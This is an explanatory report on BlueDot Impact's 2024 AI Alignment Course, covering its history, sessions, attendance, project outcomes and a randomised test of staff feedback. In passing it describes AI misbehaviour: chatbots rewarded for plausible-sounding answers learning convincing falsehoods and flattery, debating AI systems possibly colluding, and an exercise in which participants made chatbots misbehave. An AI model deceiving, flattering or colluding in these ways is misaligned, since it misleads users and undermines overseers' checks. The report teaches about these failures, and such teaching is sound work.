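# BlueDot Impact's 2024 AI Alignment Course

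## The course, its origins and its size

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, or, in the words of the home page of BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Course*, systems "aligned with our intentions". The problem is hard because developers train modern AI largely by rewarding good results rather than by writing out rules, so a system can do well in training and still pursue something nobody wanted.

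BlueDot Impact is a UK nonprofit that runs part-time online courses on alignment, AI governance (law and policy) and pandemics. Its founders set it up in Cambridge in August 2022 and later moved it to London. It had five staff in mid-2024. For years it called its AI courses AI Safety Fundamentals, so older web pages and many CVs use that name. It ran the alignment course three times in 2024, starting in March, June and October.

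The course had a narrower purpose than its title suggests. BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* (2024) describes its aim as helping people contribute to technical research on making AI safe, especially from catastrophic risks. They might do so as research scientists, research engineers or programme managers. An engineer who wanted to apply known safety methods to a shopping app was a poor fit, and BlueDot sent people who wanted policy jobs to its governance course. Someone researching bias in credit models might get in with strong technical skills, but BlueDot gave priority to people working on catastrophic risks. BlueDot used a language model to sort the rejected applications for the June round by their main fault, and staff spot-checked the results. Of the rejected applicants, 35% had misunderstood the focus of the course, and another 54% were too vague about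 what they would do afterwards. The actual intake was broader than the ideal one. One of the March graduates whom BlueDot Impact (2024) quotes had no technical background and was about to start a master's degree in AI ethics.

### From a reading group to a nonprofit

The course began as a way to help newcomers to a reading group. Jamie Bernardi, later a co-founder of BlueDot, ran the group in Cambridge, where it discussed technical AI safety papers. Newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and didn't come back, while the regulars kept explaining the same basics. Dewi Erwan, another future co-founder, worked with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, on a curriculum to teach beginners those basics. Beginners had few other resources at the time. The usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or talk to the researchers.

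Ngo compiled and maintained the reading list, which gave an overview of the alignment problem and the main lines of research on it. Erwan tried the course with a couple of groups in Cambridge. When the pandemic came, Erwan opened applications online, and about 230 people from around the world applied. The round that began in January 2022 had 450 applications and 342 offers of a place. Erwan and Bernardi ran that round as staff of EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, and BlueDot split off from the group later that year.

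The next round ran from February to April 2023, with eight weeks of reading and small-group discussion and then a four-week project, at around four hours a week. Ngo, by then at OpenAI, again designed the content. The unit list survives in BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*:

- Unit 0: introduction to machine learning
- Unit 1: artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work
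- Unit 2: reward misspecification (rewarding the wrong thing) and instrumental convergence (very different goals calling for the same means, such as money or staying switched on)
- Unit 3: goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but departs from the intended one in new situations
- Unit 4: task decomposition for scalable oversight, or splitting work that is too hard to check whole into pieces that people can check
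- Unit 5: adversarial techniques for scalable oversight, such as having AI systems look for faults in each other's answers
- Unit 6: interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model
- Unit 7: governance
- Unit 8: agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised decision-makers
- Unit 9: careers and projects

The course had ten units for eight weeks. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, a set of notes by a participant named Reynolds, explains most of the mismatch. Week seven covered governance by default, with agent foundations as the alternative. Unit 0 was preparation.

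The project was the weak part of the 2023 round. Many projects were closer to career planning than to research, and few turned out well. BlueDot Impact says this was the first alignment round to include a project, although an earlier version of Ngo's curriculum had a project week tentatively planned at the end. BlueDot then did not run the alignment course for a year. It says that during 2023 it replaced a static web page with a course site where students could tick off readings, built a video-call tool that recorded attendance, and automated moving people between groups, which had taken staff five to ten minutes each time.

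### How the 2024 course worked for a participant

People applied through a web form. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, says that BlueDot based most decisions on the answers to three open questions, with a slight preference for working professionals. Adam Jones ran the alignment course, and most of the published evidence on the 2024 rounds comes from his reviews of it. He is frank about what went wrong, but he is assessing his own work. Each application got an overall grade from "strong no" to "strong yes". From March onwards, a language model helped with the scoring, but a person still made every decision. The course was free, and BlueDot was funded mainly by grants. Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, recounts that BlueDot had considered charging but dropped the idea after several promising applicants,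 especially students and civil servants, said that the cost would stop them from taking part.

Accepted applicants confirmed their places by marking their free hours on an online calendar. Some marked only one-hour gaps, too short for the two-hour meetings, so BlueDot changed the tool to require longer blocks. A scheduling program then grouped people with overlapping free hours and similar experience into cohorts. Each cohort met weekly with the same facilitator, who led the discussion from a written plan. BlueDot Impact describes a student joining five to eight others, though in practice Jones kept the maximum at around eight or nine.

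The first meeting was an 80-minute icebreaker, with introductions, short one-to-one chats and an agreement on how to run discussions. In each week of the learning phase that followed, participants spent two to three hours on set readings and written exercises, then joined a video call of 1 hour 50 minutes. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*, written for the March round, schedules the call almost to the minute for the facilitator. The first full session opens with 15 minutes on questions from the reading. Then everyone writes down what past software disasters might imply for a world that relies on AI, compares notes with one other person, and discusses the question with the whole group. After a break, the cohort does a 45-minute role-play. It imagines learning that a secretive company will release an AI in 24 hours that can do many of the jobs people can do remotely, and has to decide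 how to respond.

BlueDot Impact's *Policies* required participants to attend a meeting every week, but anyone who couldn't make the usual time could join another cohort for that week.

In the project phase, participants worked on their own projects, typically research or writing, and still met weekly for feedback. The best projects won cash prizes. In the March round, participants could earn a certificate either by attending almost all the learning-phase sessions or by attending most of them and submitting a project that BlueDot judged to be of at least moderate quality. BlueDot settled on that rule late, so participants went through much of the course without knowing what they had to do to pass.

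BlueDot described the course as eight weeks of learning and four of projects. The March plans contain twelve meetings, but one of the eight "learning" weeks is the icebreaker, which leaves seven sessions with content. BlueDot added an eighth content session for June. By September 2024, BlueDot Impact's *Modular AI Safety courses proposal* listed four weeks of icebreaker and introductory material, four of core content and five of projects for the alignment and governance courses, a total of 13 weeks.

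### How many people took it

BlueDot has not published the number of participants or cohorts for any of the three rounds. Its reviews give many percentages but almost never the totals behind them.

| Round | Dates | Applications | Participants | Cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Applications closed 7 February; course began 3 March | Over 1,000 | Not published | Not published |
| June 2024 | Applications closed 3 June; first session 18 June; ended in October | Not published | Not published | Not published |
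| October 2024 | Began in October | Not published | Not published | Not published |

BlueDot Impact notes that the March round also appears in older material as the "Early 2024" or "April 2024" course. The figure for March comes from Jones's remark that staff read over a thousand applications.

BlueDot Impact has not published the number of participants in the June 2024 round, but its other figures imply at least about 130. It reports on an experiment that covered 81 project proposals received before 29 August, and the share that became finished projects works out at about 66. Half of all participants submitted a project, according to Jones (2024) in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*. The total would be higher if some projects came from people who sent no proposal before 29 August.

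BlueDot's plans imply a higher figure. In June 2024 BlueDot Impact asked donors for $200,000 to $400,000 per round, enough to train 400 students. It also expected to train about 3,000 people that year, or around 330 per round if three courses each ran three times. These are targets from a fundraising document, not enrolment figures. By March 2025 BlueDot was accepting 28% of alignment applicants. At that rate, a thousand applications would have meant about 280 places in March 2024. A few hundred people per round seems a fair guess.

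Jones says that the number of facilitators usually limited the number of places, and that it did so in March too. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Teaching Fellow* (2024), a job advert for the June round, a facilitator normally took one or two cohorts of six to eight people. A round of 400 people would have about 57 cohorts of seven and need 29 to 57 facilitators. BlueDot responded by creating the role of Teaching Fellow, a facilitator on a part-time or full-time contract who led five to ten cohorts. Six to twelve Teaching Fellows could cover the same round.

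Teaching Fellows, who led the discussions, earned £4,900 to £9,600 a round. If the lower figure was for five cohorts and the higher for ten, that is roughly £120 to £160 per participant. Before the middle of 2024, BlueDot Impact forecast that its total cost per student, across all its courses, would fall from £1,200 in 2023 to £550 in 2024. Teaching Fellows' pay would be about a quarter of the new figure. The fall looks less dramatic when compared with the 2022 alignment round, which BlueDot said cost £440 a student, though that figure may have covered different expenses.

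### What became of the 2022 participants

The best evidence that the course changes careers comes from the January 2022 round, in which BlueDot Impact offered places to 342 people. Their application forms asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, experience in AI safety and career plans. BlueDot later used these forms to judge that 18 of the 342 (5%) were working on AI safety when they got in. In early 2024 it sent out a survey and checked the same people's LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts. It counted 123 working on AI safety more or less full-time, which it reports as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is closer to 36%.

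BlueDot doesn't claim full credit for the increase of 105 people. In their applications, 85 of them had already said they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot claims only that the course got them there sooner or made them better at the job. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot concludes that these 20 would not be in the field without the course, although the body of its analysis says this only of "most" of them. The round cost £440 for each of 342 students, or about £150,000 in total, which is about £7,500 for each of the 20.

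The figure of 20 is based on the plans people stated on their application forms in 2022 and their survey answers two years later, both as interpreted by BlueDot, which ran the course. Its reliability depends on how accurately people described their plans. There was no comparison group. BlueDot reported nothing about the 108 applicants who got no offer. Some of them presumably also ended up in AI safety, particularly since ChatGPT came out in the middle of the period and the field drew far more attention afterwards. BlueDot also lacked reliable attendance records for 2022, so it couldn't check whether the people who changed career had attended. I would be surprised if the true number were zero, since it is at least suggestive when somebody with no plans in the field takes a course on it and then goes to work in it.

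All of this also concerns an older version of the course. In 2022 the curriculum was a fixed list of readings, and the discussion plans were a few open-ended prompts. In June 2024 BlueDot Impact wrote that it believed its 2024 courses were far more effective, but the first of that year's three alignment rounds had only just finished, and it was much too early to see what its participants would go on to do.

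## The March 2024 round and the redesign

BlueDot spent part of 2023 rebuilding the course and first ran the new version in the March 2024 round. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* says the redesign drew on the science of learning. In practice, the weekly call built on the exercises that participants had written beforehand.

### What BlueDot cut, merged and added

The clearest cut was agent foundations, the theoretical unit that participants in 2023 could take instead of governance. Dropping it left the course with very little theoretical research, though most beginners probably wouldn't have got much out of a single week on it. The remaining material leaned towards experiments on language models, the kind of safety work that AI companies do.

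BlueDot also combined two units on scalable oversight into one session. Scalable oversight means helping people judge AI work too complex for them to check unaided. One of the old units covered task decomposition. By early 2024, BlueDot believed that few safety researchers were still pursuing it directly, because many problems don't break down into simple parts. BlueDot merged the 2023 units on rewarding the wrong thing and learning the wrong goal into another session. This made room for a new session on the training method behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

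The governance material became more concrete. According to BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7*, most of the 2023 readings dealt with strategy research and building the field, not with specific policies. In the March session, participants considered whether specific policies would reduce the risk. BlueDot had started a separate governance course by then, which presumably allowed the alignment course to be narrower.

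Preparing all this took more staff time than anything else in the round. Jones complains that there were no good introductions to several core topics, including scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability and technical governance. BlueDot therefore wrote some itself, and participants often called them among the best readings on the course. Language models were little help because they invented readings and often got technical concepts wrong. They were more useful for drafting comprehension questions, although Jones threw away about 80% of the drafts.

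### The seven sessions

The first session, on AI and the years ahead, included the software disasters and the role-play about a secretive company. In the second part of the role-play, as BlueDot Impact planned it, North Korea announces hours after the release that it has stolen the model, and threatens to cause harm with it unless the United States gives it resources for more nuclear weapons. Some participants doubted that any of the scenario was realistic, and BlueDot adjusted it.

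Session 2 covered what AI safety is and divided alignment failures into outer and inner misalignment. *What is AI alignment?* (Jones, 2024), an introduction published two days before the course began, explains the terms as the course used them. In outer misalignment, developers give the system the wrong goal. If people reward a chatbot for answers that sound right, it can learn to produce convincing falsehoods. In inner misalignment, the goal is right but the system learns a different one. In BlueDot Impact's example, a system earns rewards for solving mazes whose exits are always in the bottom right corner. It learns to head for that corner and gets stuck there when the exit is somewhere else. According to the article, many real failures don't fit neatly into either category.

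Session 3 covered two ways of training a model on feedback:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly.
- Constitutional AI: people write a set of principles, and an AI system uses them to give the feedback instead.

Participants planned an assistant that would follow Wikipedia's style manual, which runs to more than 50,000 words, and then discussed what to do if nobody available knew the manual well enough to grade the answers. Later in the call they tried to make real chatbots misbehave. The plan lists ten problems, such as flattering the user's opinions or making things up, and BlueDot had reproduced eight of them with ChatGPT 3.5.

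Session 4, on scalable oversight, took up the question of what to do when human feedback isn't good enough. BlueDot Impact explains the main proposals in its introduction:

- Task decomposition: people check a summary of each page of a book, then chapter summaries made from those, then the summary of the whole book.
- Recursive reward modelling: an AI assistant helps people judge another AI's work, their better judgements help train a better model, and that model becomes the next assistant.
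- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. The more persuasive side may be wrong, and the two systems might collude.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, mistakes included, and see whether it ends up better than its teacher. OpenAI found in 2023 that this worked quite well on some tasks and very poorly on others.

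The introduction also warns that perfect feedback wouldn't settle the matter, since a system could still learn the wrong goal from it.

Session 5 covered mechanistic interpretability. Participants learned about features (patterns inside the network that stand for something, such as a dog's head), circuits (connected features that carry out a computation), and superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Dictionary learning is a method for separating those features. The cohort spent seven minutes browsing features that the AI company Anthropic had found this way, looking for ones that Anthropic seemed to have misinterpreted.

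Session 6 covered technical approaches to governance. Participants voted on six proposals, including minimum security standards for American AI labs and a ban on private American companies training models 100 times larger than GPT-4. A later version of the session, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7*, has readings on governing AI through access to computing power, on evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and on watermarking (marking AI output so others can recognise it).

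The last session of the learning phase was about contributing to the field. Participants commented on each other's project plans and then career plans. A few people disliked the career part and thought it didn't fit the rest of the course. BlueDot kept it, given the purpose of the course.

### One exercise, step by step

Participants most consistently praised the "teach, swap, explain" format, which filled 40 minutes of session 2. Before the call, each participant researched a real case of an AI system doing something its developers didn't want. The facilitator took two minutes to explain the rules and paired people who had studied different cases.

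If one partner had studied the maze and the other the chatbot, the first had seven minutes to teach the maze case without looking at notes while the second asked questions. By the end, the listener had to be able to explain from memory what the system was supposed to do, what it did, and whether the misalignment was outer or inner. The facilitator then messaged all the pairs, and they swapped roles for another seven minutes.

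The whole cohort then met again for 21 minutes. The facilitator picked two to four people, and each explained the case they had just heard about, not the one they had researched. The original teacher said whether the account was accurate, and the group discussed it briefly.

The design used a well-known effect in psychology: people remember material better when they recall it than when they reread it. It also gave people a reason to do their homework, since a partner was relying on them, but the exercise went badly when somebody turned up unprepared. BlueDot used the same format for oversight methods in session 4 and for policies in session 6.

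### Ratings and attendance

Participants could rate each reading out of five on the course site. The core readings averaged 4.35 across 6,118 ratings, according to Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. Videos scored highest, at 4.5. The lowest scores, both 3.7, went to an article on the chipmaker Nvidia and an introduction to mechanistic interpretability. The ratings come from people who did the reading, and anyone who had dropped out by week five presumably didn't rate the later readings. Few of the optional readings had more than 20 readers.

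Jones compares attendance, which is a harder test, with that of the previous alignment course, which he dates to March 2023, and of BlueDot's first pandemics course.

| Course | Last learning session | First project session | Last project session | Submitted a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, March 2024 | 74% | 54% | 39% | 36% |
| Alignment, March 2023 | 44% (estimate) | Not published | Not published | 17% |
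| Pandemics, October 2023 | 62% | Not published | 35% | 25% |

The improvement on 2023 looks enormous, but the 44% figure is unreliable because BlueDot Impact admits that it wasn't tracking attendance at the start of 2023 and that participants' own reports were patchy. The share of participants submitting a project is more reliable, and it more than doubled. However, BlueDot asked for something quite different in the two rounds, and it later called the 2023 project phase "totally unstructured and not helpful", so that phase was easy to improve on. Something clearly got better, but BlueDot had also changed the curriculum, the course site, the application process and the support for projects between the rounds, so nobody can say which change was responsible.

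The pandemics course is a better comparison because BlueDot had reliable attendance records for it. Attendance in the alignment round was 12 percentage points higher than in that course at the end of the learning phase, but only 4 points higher at the last project session. A gap as small as 4 points is weak evidence, since Jones's later review of the June round gives March's attendance at the end of the learning phase as 71%, not 74%.

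Jones also cites open online courses, where completion rates are usually 2% to 15% for eight-week courses and 1% to 8% for twelve-week ones. This comparison makes BlueDot look better than it should, because anyone can join an open course with a click and forget about it. BlueDot's participants were selected, and a facilitator and a few other participants would notice if they missed a week. Attending the last session also isn't the same as completing a course. A fair test would compare BlueDot with other selective courses taught in small groups, or offer places at random among suitable applicants.

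### Did BlueDot pick the right people?

BlueDot had graded every application before the course, so Jones could check whether the grades predicted three outcomes. Facilitators identified 11% of the "strong yes" participants as especially promising, against 5% of the others. Of the "strong yes" participants, 14% produced a high-quality project, against 12% of the others. "High-quality" was BlueDot's top project grade and required a project to be novel, well explained, useful to other people and directly relevant to AI safety. Among the "strong yes" participants, 28% missed no more than one session, against 30% of the others.

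Only the first difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and this is weak evidence because with three tests, the chance that at least one comes out significant by luck is roughly one in seven. Facilitators also varied a lot in how readily they recommended people. Jones suspects that the strongest applicants were keener but also busier, that some saw no need for a project because they already did similar work in their jobs, and that these effects cancelled out.

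Selection may still have been useful, because the comparison covers only people BlueDot accepted, and the applicants it turned down might have done far worse. However, when Jones looked up a few rejected applicants, he concluded that BlueDot should probably have taken them.

Jones does see some predictive power in the grades, because applicants graded "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of its "strong participants". But Jones counted people as strong if they had a "strong yes" grade, produced a high-quality project or impressed a facilitator. Everyone with the top grade therefore qualified automatically, which lowers the share of "neutral" people whether or not the grades predict anything.

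Career stage was more informative. PhD students had the highest rate of high-quality projects, at 27%, while postdocs and professors had the lowest, at 6%. Professionals attended the most meetings, averaging 7.6 of the twelve, compared with 5.9 for undergraduates and 4.5 for school pupils, even though BlueDot had admitted only a few pupils and had tried to choose committed ones. Jones also gives averages that exclude people who never came, which are 8.5 for professionals and 7.6 for undergraduates. These imply that about 11% of the professionals and 22% of the undergraduates never attended a meeting. Jones decided to favour PhD students and professionals in future. He doesn't say how many people were in each group, so the PhD figure in particular could be based on only a handful of projects.

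Where applicants had heard of the course also mattered. Among participants who came from LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people interested in AI safety, 30% produced a high-quality project. BlueDot's LinkedIn adverts brought in few participants. A third of them dropped out, and none of the LinkedIn group produced a high-quality project or earned a facilitator's recommendation.

### The project phase

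In the project phase, participants were supposed to put in at least four hours a week, and the weekly meetings were much shorter than before. In the first meeting, each person had about eight minutes alone with the facilitator while the others chatted in pairs. The next two meetings took about half an hour each.

*How to do an excellent AI alignment project* (Jones, 2024) mostly advised participants to do less. They should name one thing they would produce, test the idea quickly before the first project meeting, and avoid big changes of direction after the second. For instance, someone interested in weak-to-strong generalisation should get it working with two models on one task before considering more. In earlier rounds, some people had spent most of their time planning. The guidance came out on 10 April, more than five weeks into the course, and participants had been asking for it. Facilitators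 also thought many of BlueDot's suggested projects were too ambitious for newcomers.

BlueDot offered participants small prizes and grants. There were seven prizes of £100 or £200, for categories such as the best interpretability project and the best interactive deliverable. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment project prize categories* also lists three runner-up prizes of £50, bringing the total to £1,150. Rapid grants reimbursed participants for expenses such as computing time, software and travel. Jones expected the grant scheme to cost about £2,250, including up to £250 of staff time. The median grant was £200. BlueDot approved 93% of requests and took about seven hours on average to decide.

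Two of the prize-winning projects had received grants. Most applicants said that without the money they would drop their project or do a much weaker one, but they had an obvious reason to say that. One participant's experience is better evidence that the scheme made a difference. They had assumed that running some AI models would cost thousands of pounds, and the scheme's existence prompted them to work out the real cost. It was about £10, which they paid themselves.

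### What went wrong

Attendance was 75% and 74% at the last two learning sessions, then fell to 54% at the first project session. Between the two phases, there was a week's gap and BlueDot moved participants into new cohorts with others doing similar projects, often at a different time of the week. Participants and facilitators complained, and one facilitator said the old cohorts "had built a bond" that would have kept people involved. Jones called the reshuffle a mistake and resolved to keep cohorts together in future.

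The reshuffle probably explains only part of the fall. Working alone on a project takes more effort than attending a discussion, and people without a good project idea had a natural point to stop. The figures also understate participation in the project phase, because some participants skipped the meetings to work on their own or arranged to meet their facilitator one-to-one.

The course site caused the most complaints. In the end-of-course survey, 16% of responses mentioned technical problems, mainly losing written answers to exercises. BlueDot eventually advised people to keep a copy elsewhere. Many did, so Jones couldn't see much of what participants had written and had to judge the exercises from general feedback. A new system for removing people who missed two sessions in a row also had a bug. It removed some participants who should have stayed and emailed others to say they had been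 removed when they hadn't.

Participants made 1,052 requests to change cohort, which would be three or four each if the round had about 300 people. Software handled most of them, but about 160 needed a member of staff to find a place, often for someone with very few free hours. The switching tool was slow and at one point stopped working, which led to a surge in manual requests. The switching also affected people who stayed in their cohorts. One participant counted only two or three regulars in theirs. Manual requests fell quite a bit once BlueDot made people explain why they couldn't attend their usual session or switch automatically.

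## The June 2024 round and the test of project feedback

BlueDot Impact kept most of the course the same for June. Participants had liked the March round, and there was little time for another redesign because the June discussions began two weeks before Jones published his reviews of March. Most of the changes BlueDot lists concern projects, the part of the March round where the most people dropped out.

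### Changes to the taught sessions

The March round had included a "week 0" on the basics of machine learning, with readings and exercises but no discussion. Participants had to do it in the same week as their icebreaker call, and people mixed up the two. BlueDot dropped week 0 and put its essential material into session 1. To make room, it moved part of session 1 into session 2 and made some readings optional. For every session, participants now did the readings and exercises on a topic and then discussed it.

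BlueDot also added a session on robustness, unlearning and control, which became session 5. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it misbehave. Machine unlearning means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Both were active research areas that participants had expressed interest in. AI control (safeguards against models that may be misaligned) had been in the governance session, where it was a little out of place and took time from a crowded topic. Another reason for the new session was that most BlueDot courses had eight sessions and this one had seven. Every reading in the new session had an average rating above 4 out of 5, although some people found the introductory video too basic.

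BlueDot also added self-marked comprehension questions to each session of the learning phase. Some people had wanted graded quizzes, and Jones says the questions were well received. Several sessions also gained optional technical exercises, because 6% of responses to the March survey had asked for more technical content. Some June participants still wanted more coding.

### More help with projects

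In June, BlueDot kept cohorts together for the project phase because it had decided that regrouping them in March was a mistake. Its governance course had already made the same change, with promising early results. One advantage of regrouping was that people working on similar topics could help each other. Some June participants found their cohort's comments less useful because the others worked in different areas and lacked the relevant expertise.

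Participants got a template for planning the project and another for writing it up. They set goals and checked their progress in the weekly calls. BlueDot made the requirements for peer feedback more explicit. It also publicised the judging criteria earlier, so people knew that clear communication would count.

The most common question about projects had been whether there were good examples to look at. In April, Jones could offer only governance projects, because the 2023 alignment projects were mostly unsuitable and BlueDot didn't have permission to share them. By June, BlueDot could send people to the best work from March.

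One of the March prize-winners shows a realistic scale for a project. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) built a toy version of a proposal for scalable oversight. In that proposal, one model predicts what a person will conclude about a question, and another looks for arguments that would shift the prediction. Holmes showed that freely available language models could play these roles. The project did not yet include the training steps, so it couldn't test whether the proposal makes AI safer, but it gave other people something to build on.

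Projects didn't have to involve programming AI models. Mylius's *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* took up a method engineers use to trace accidents to their underlying causes, and was a runner-up for the strategy prize. Mylius had led an engineering team and took the course to help decide whether to move into AI safety.

### More projects and higher grades

Jones reports a large improvement in projects and a small fall in attendance during the learning phase.

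| | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who submitted a project | 36% | 50% |
| Share of submitted projects graded high-quality | 42% | 56% |
| Participants who submitted a high-quality project | 15% | 28% |
| Attendance at the last learning session | 71% or 74% | 67% |

The third row is the product of the two above it. The share of participants producing high-quality work almost doubled, from about 15% in March (0.36 × 0.42) to 28% in June (0.50 × 0.56). If judges had given the top grade as often in June as in March, the June figure would have been 21% (0.50 × 0.42). So a little under half of the rise came from more people submitting projects, and the rest came from higher grades.

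The rise in submissions is the more trustworthy of the two findings, since it only requires counting. It may be slightly overstated, because Jones calculated the 36% for March while late projects were still arriving and still used it in his June review, though he had expected them to add another 1% to 3%.

The grades are harder to compare because BlueDot changed how it found judges. It had previously relied on staff, some facilitators and people it knew. For June it advertised the job, and many people applied after seeing it in the newsletter of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Applicants were tested by judging a project and writing feedback on it, and those who passed scored the real projects against a set of criteria. This is probably a better way to choose judges, but the new ones may have been more generous. Jones doesn't report having any March projects regraded to check.

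Jones's own impressions suggest that the jump in grades overstates the improvement a little. The top grade was supposed to reward, in large part, novel ideas and clear writing. He thought participants' written communication was only slightly better than in March. They had become better at telling good research ideas from bad ones, and he thought the planning template had helped, but most had only gone from "poor" to "okay".

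BlueDot may also have recruited different people for the June round. It stopped advertising to university students and concentrated on working professionals, who had attended more reliably in March. Adverts on LinkedIn cost about £228 per accepted applicant, compared with £345 on Twitter, and BlueDot rated the LinkedIn applicants slightly higher than those from other sources. If the June round had fewer undergraduates, submissions might have risen even without the templates. BlueDot hasn't published a breakdown that would settle this.

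Attendance at session 8, the last of the learning phase, was 67%, down from 71% or 74% in March (Jones's two reviews give different figures). Jones suspects the extra week caused the fall. It can probably explain only part of it, because attendance in March fell by only one percentage point between the last two learning sessions. But people may have left faster in the middle of the course, where BlueDot put the new session.

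BlueDot disbanded some cohorts that had become too small as people left. Their members had to join other groups, sometimes at a new time, which was much the same disruption that keeping cohorts together was meant to prevent. In one case BlueDot gave a cohort and its facilitator little warning and no chance to carry on, which Jones says was probably a mistake.

Attendance in the project phase was better than in March, and far fewer people disappeared between the two phases, although Jones gives no figures. He thinks the changes to the project phase were responsible but can't say which ones, because BlueDot introduced nearly all of them for everyone at once. The exception was written feedback from staff, which only some participants got.

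### The test of staff feedback

Participants sent BlueDot a proposal at the start of the project phase. Staff had time to comment properly on only about half of the proposals and weren't sure their feedback was worthwhile, so they chose at random which ones to review. If the feedback helped, BlueDot planned to hire more people to provide it in the next round.

The test covered proposals submitted before 29 August. BlueDot used randomly generated database IDs to select 41 proposals for staff feedback, and the other 40 received none. It excluded one further proposal because the participant had asked for feedback before staff had assigned the project to a group. Reviewers commented on the planning document and added an overall note on how to narrow the project or make it more novel or useful. All participants still got comments from their cohort and facilitator, so the test measured the added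 effect of staff feedback.

After the projects came in, judges scored them from 1 to 5 on communication, relevance and research quality. BlueDot Impact reports these results:

| | With staff feedback | Without staff feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 41 | 40 |
| Submitted a final project | 78% | 85% |
| Graded high-quality | 49% | 60% |
| Average communication score | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Average relevance score | 3.1 | 3.1 |
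| Average research quality score | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Average total score, out of 20 | 12.5 | 12.7 |

Research quality counted double in the total. The rounded scores add up to 3.2 + 3.1 + (2 × 3.2) = 12.7 for projects without feedback and 3.5 + 3.1 + (2 × 2.9) = 12.4 for those with it. BlueDot gives 12.5 for the second group, presumably because it added up the scores before rounding them. The group with feedback scored 0.3 higher on communication but 0.3 lower on research quality, so the double weighting put it slightly behind overall.

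None of the differences was statistically significant. BlueDot concluded that it should stop giving this feedback or change it substantially. That seems a reasonable decision about staff time, but the test was too small to show that feedback has no benefit.

The submission rates of 78% with feedback and 85% without correspond to 32 of 41 proposals and 34 of 40, a difference of 7 percentage points. The standard error of that difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is the square root of (0.78 × 0.22 / 41) + (0.85 × 0.15 / 40), or about 0.086. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a rough 95% margin of 17 points either way. The results are therefore compatible with anything from feedback lowering the submission rate by 24 points to feedback raising it by 10.

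A gain of 10 percentage points would mean one more finished project for every ten proposals reviewed, which might well be worth the effort. It would also be most of the 15 points that feedback could have added, since 85% of people who sent a proposal and got no staff feedback still submitted a project.

BlueDot's figures for high-quality projects, 49% with feedback and 60% without, may be shares of proposals, though BlueDot describes them as shares of the projects submitted. No whole number of projects out of the 32 or 34 submitted gives those percentages, but 20 of the 41 proposals and 24 of the 40 do. If BlueDot divided by proposals, about 63% of the projects submitted with feedback were high-quality, against 71% of those without. The group with feedback did worse either way, but the margin of error is more than 20 points, so this is weak evidence that feedback did any harm.

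BlueDot Impact suggests three explanations for the lack of benefit, and it hadn't tested any of them:

- Participants already got good feedback from their cohort and facilitator.
- Staff mostly commented on ideas, while a beginner's success depends more on finding the time and having the skills to carry out the project.
- Criticism at the very start may have discouraged people.

The lower submission rate could reflect discouragement or chance. The lower score for research quality counts somewhat against the feedback, because the reviewers had been trying to improve novelty and usefulness. However, only finished projects received scores, and feedback may have affected who finished.

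Participants wanted the feedback anyway. Some told BlueDot Impact that without it they couldn't tell whether their idea was any good. BlueDot's later project course promises weekly check-ins with an AI safety expert and answers "in hours, not days". The 2024 test didn't cover this kind of help, which people get while they are still doing the work.

### What participants said in interviews

In September, BlueDot interviewed participants about how they used the course. It invited several people who had dropped out, but none replied, so everyone it spoke to had completed the learning phase. Almost all of them said they had done the required readings every week, which is weak evidence about the round as a whole. Many mentioned a sense of commitment to their cohort or to BlueDot as a reason they kept going.

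The most informative question was a small memory test. Interviewers asked people to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they had studied about eight weeks earlier. Most gave a vague but correct account and understood that a model trained this way may learn to flatter people or give answers that only look right.

Few could explain how the feedback gets into the model. The answer BlueDot Impact was hoping for had four steps:

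1. People compare different answers to the same prompt.
2. Many comparisons produce a score for each answer, much as chess results produce a player's rating.
3. Developers train a separate "reward model" to predict those scores.
4. They then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for changing it too much.

The vague version may be enough for someone moving into policy, but a research engineer would need the details. Participants had found this session and the one on interpretability difficult, and some confused inner and outer alignment. Most used AI models to explain technical papers, and the explanations sometimes contained errors that participants noticed only in the discussion.

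People were anxious about the project. One worried that it had to involve machine learning engineering, although BlueDot also accepted explanatory articles, theoretical work and policy analysis. Several liked the planning template and said filling it in had led them to better ideas.

Some participants thought the course spent too much time on near-term risks, given how serious long-term risks could be. An equal number thought it spent too much on long-term risks, which sounded to them like science fiction. Equal numbers of complaints don't prove that the balance was right, especially since BlueDot meant the course to focus on catastrophic risks and some interviewees had misunderstood what it was about.

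### Criticisms of the content

Some facilitators also told BlueDot that the course didn't make its focus on catastrophic risks clear enough. Jones agreed and mainly blamed session 2, which covered what alignment is. It was also the only session whose readings weren't rated above 4 out of 5 on average. BlueDot had tried to steer people towards the relevant risks through their projects, but Jones didn't think that was enough and planned a larger revision of the session for October.

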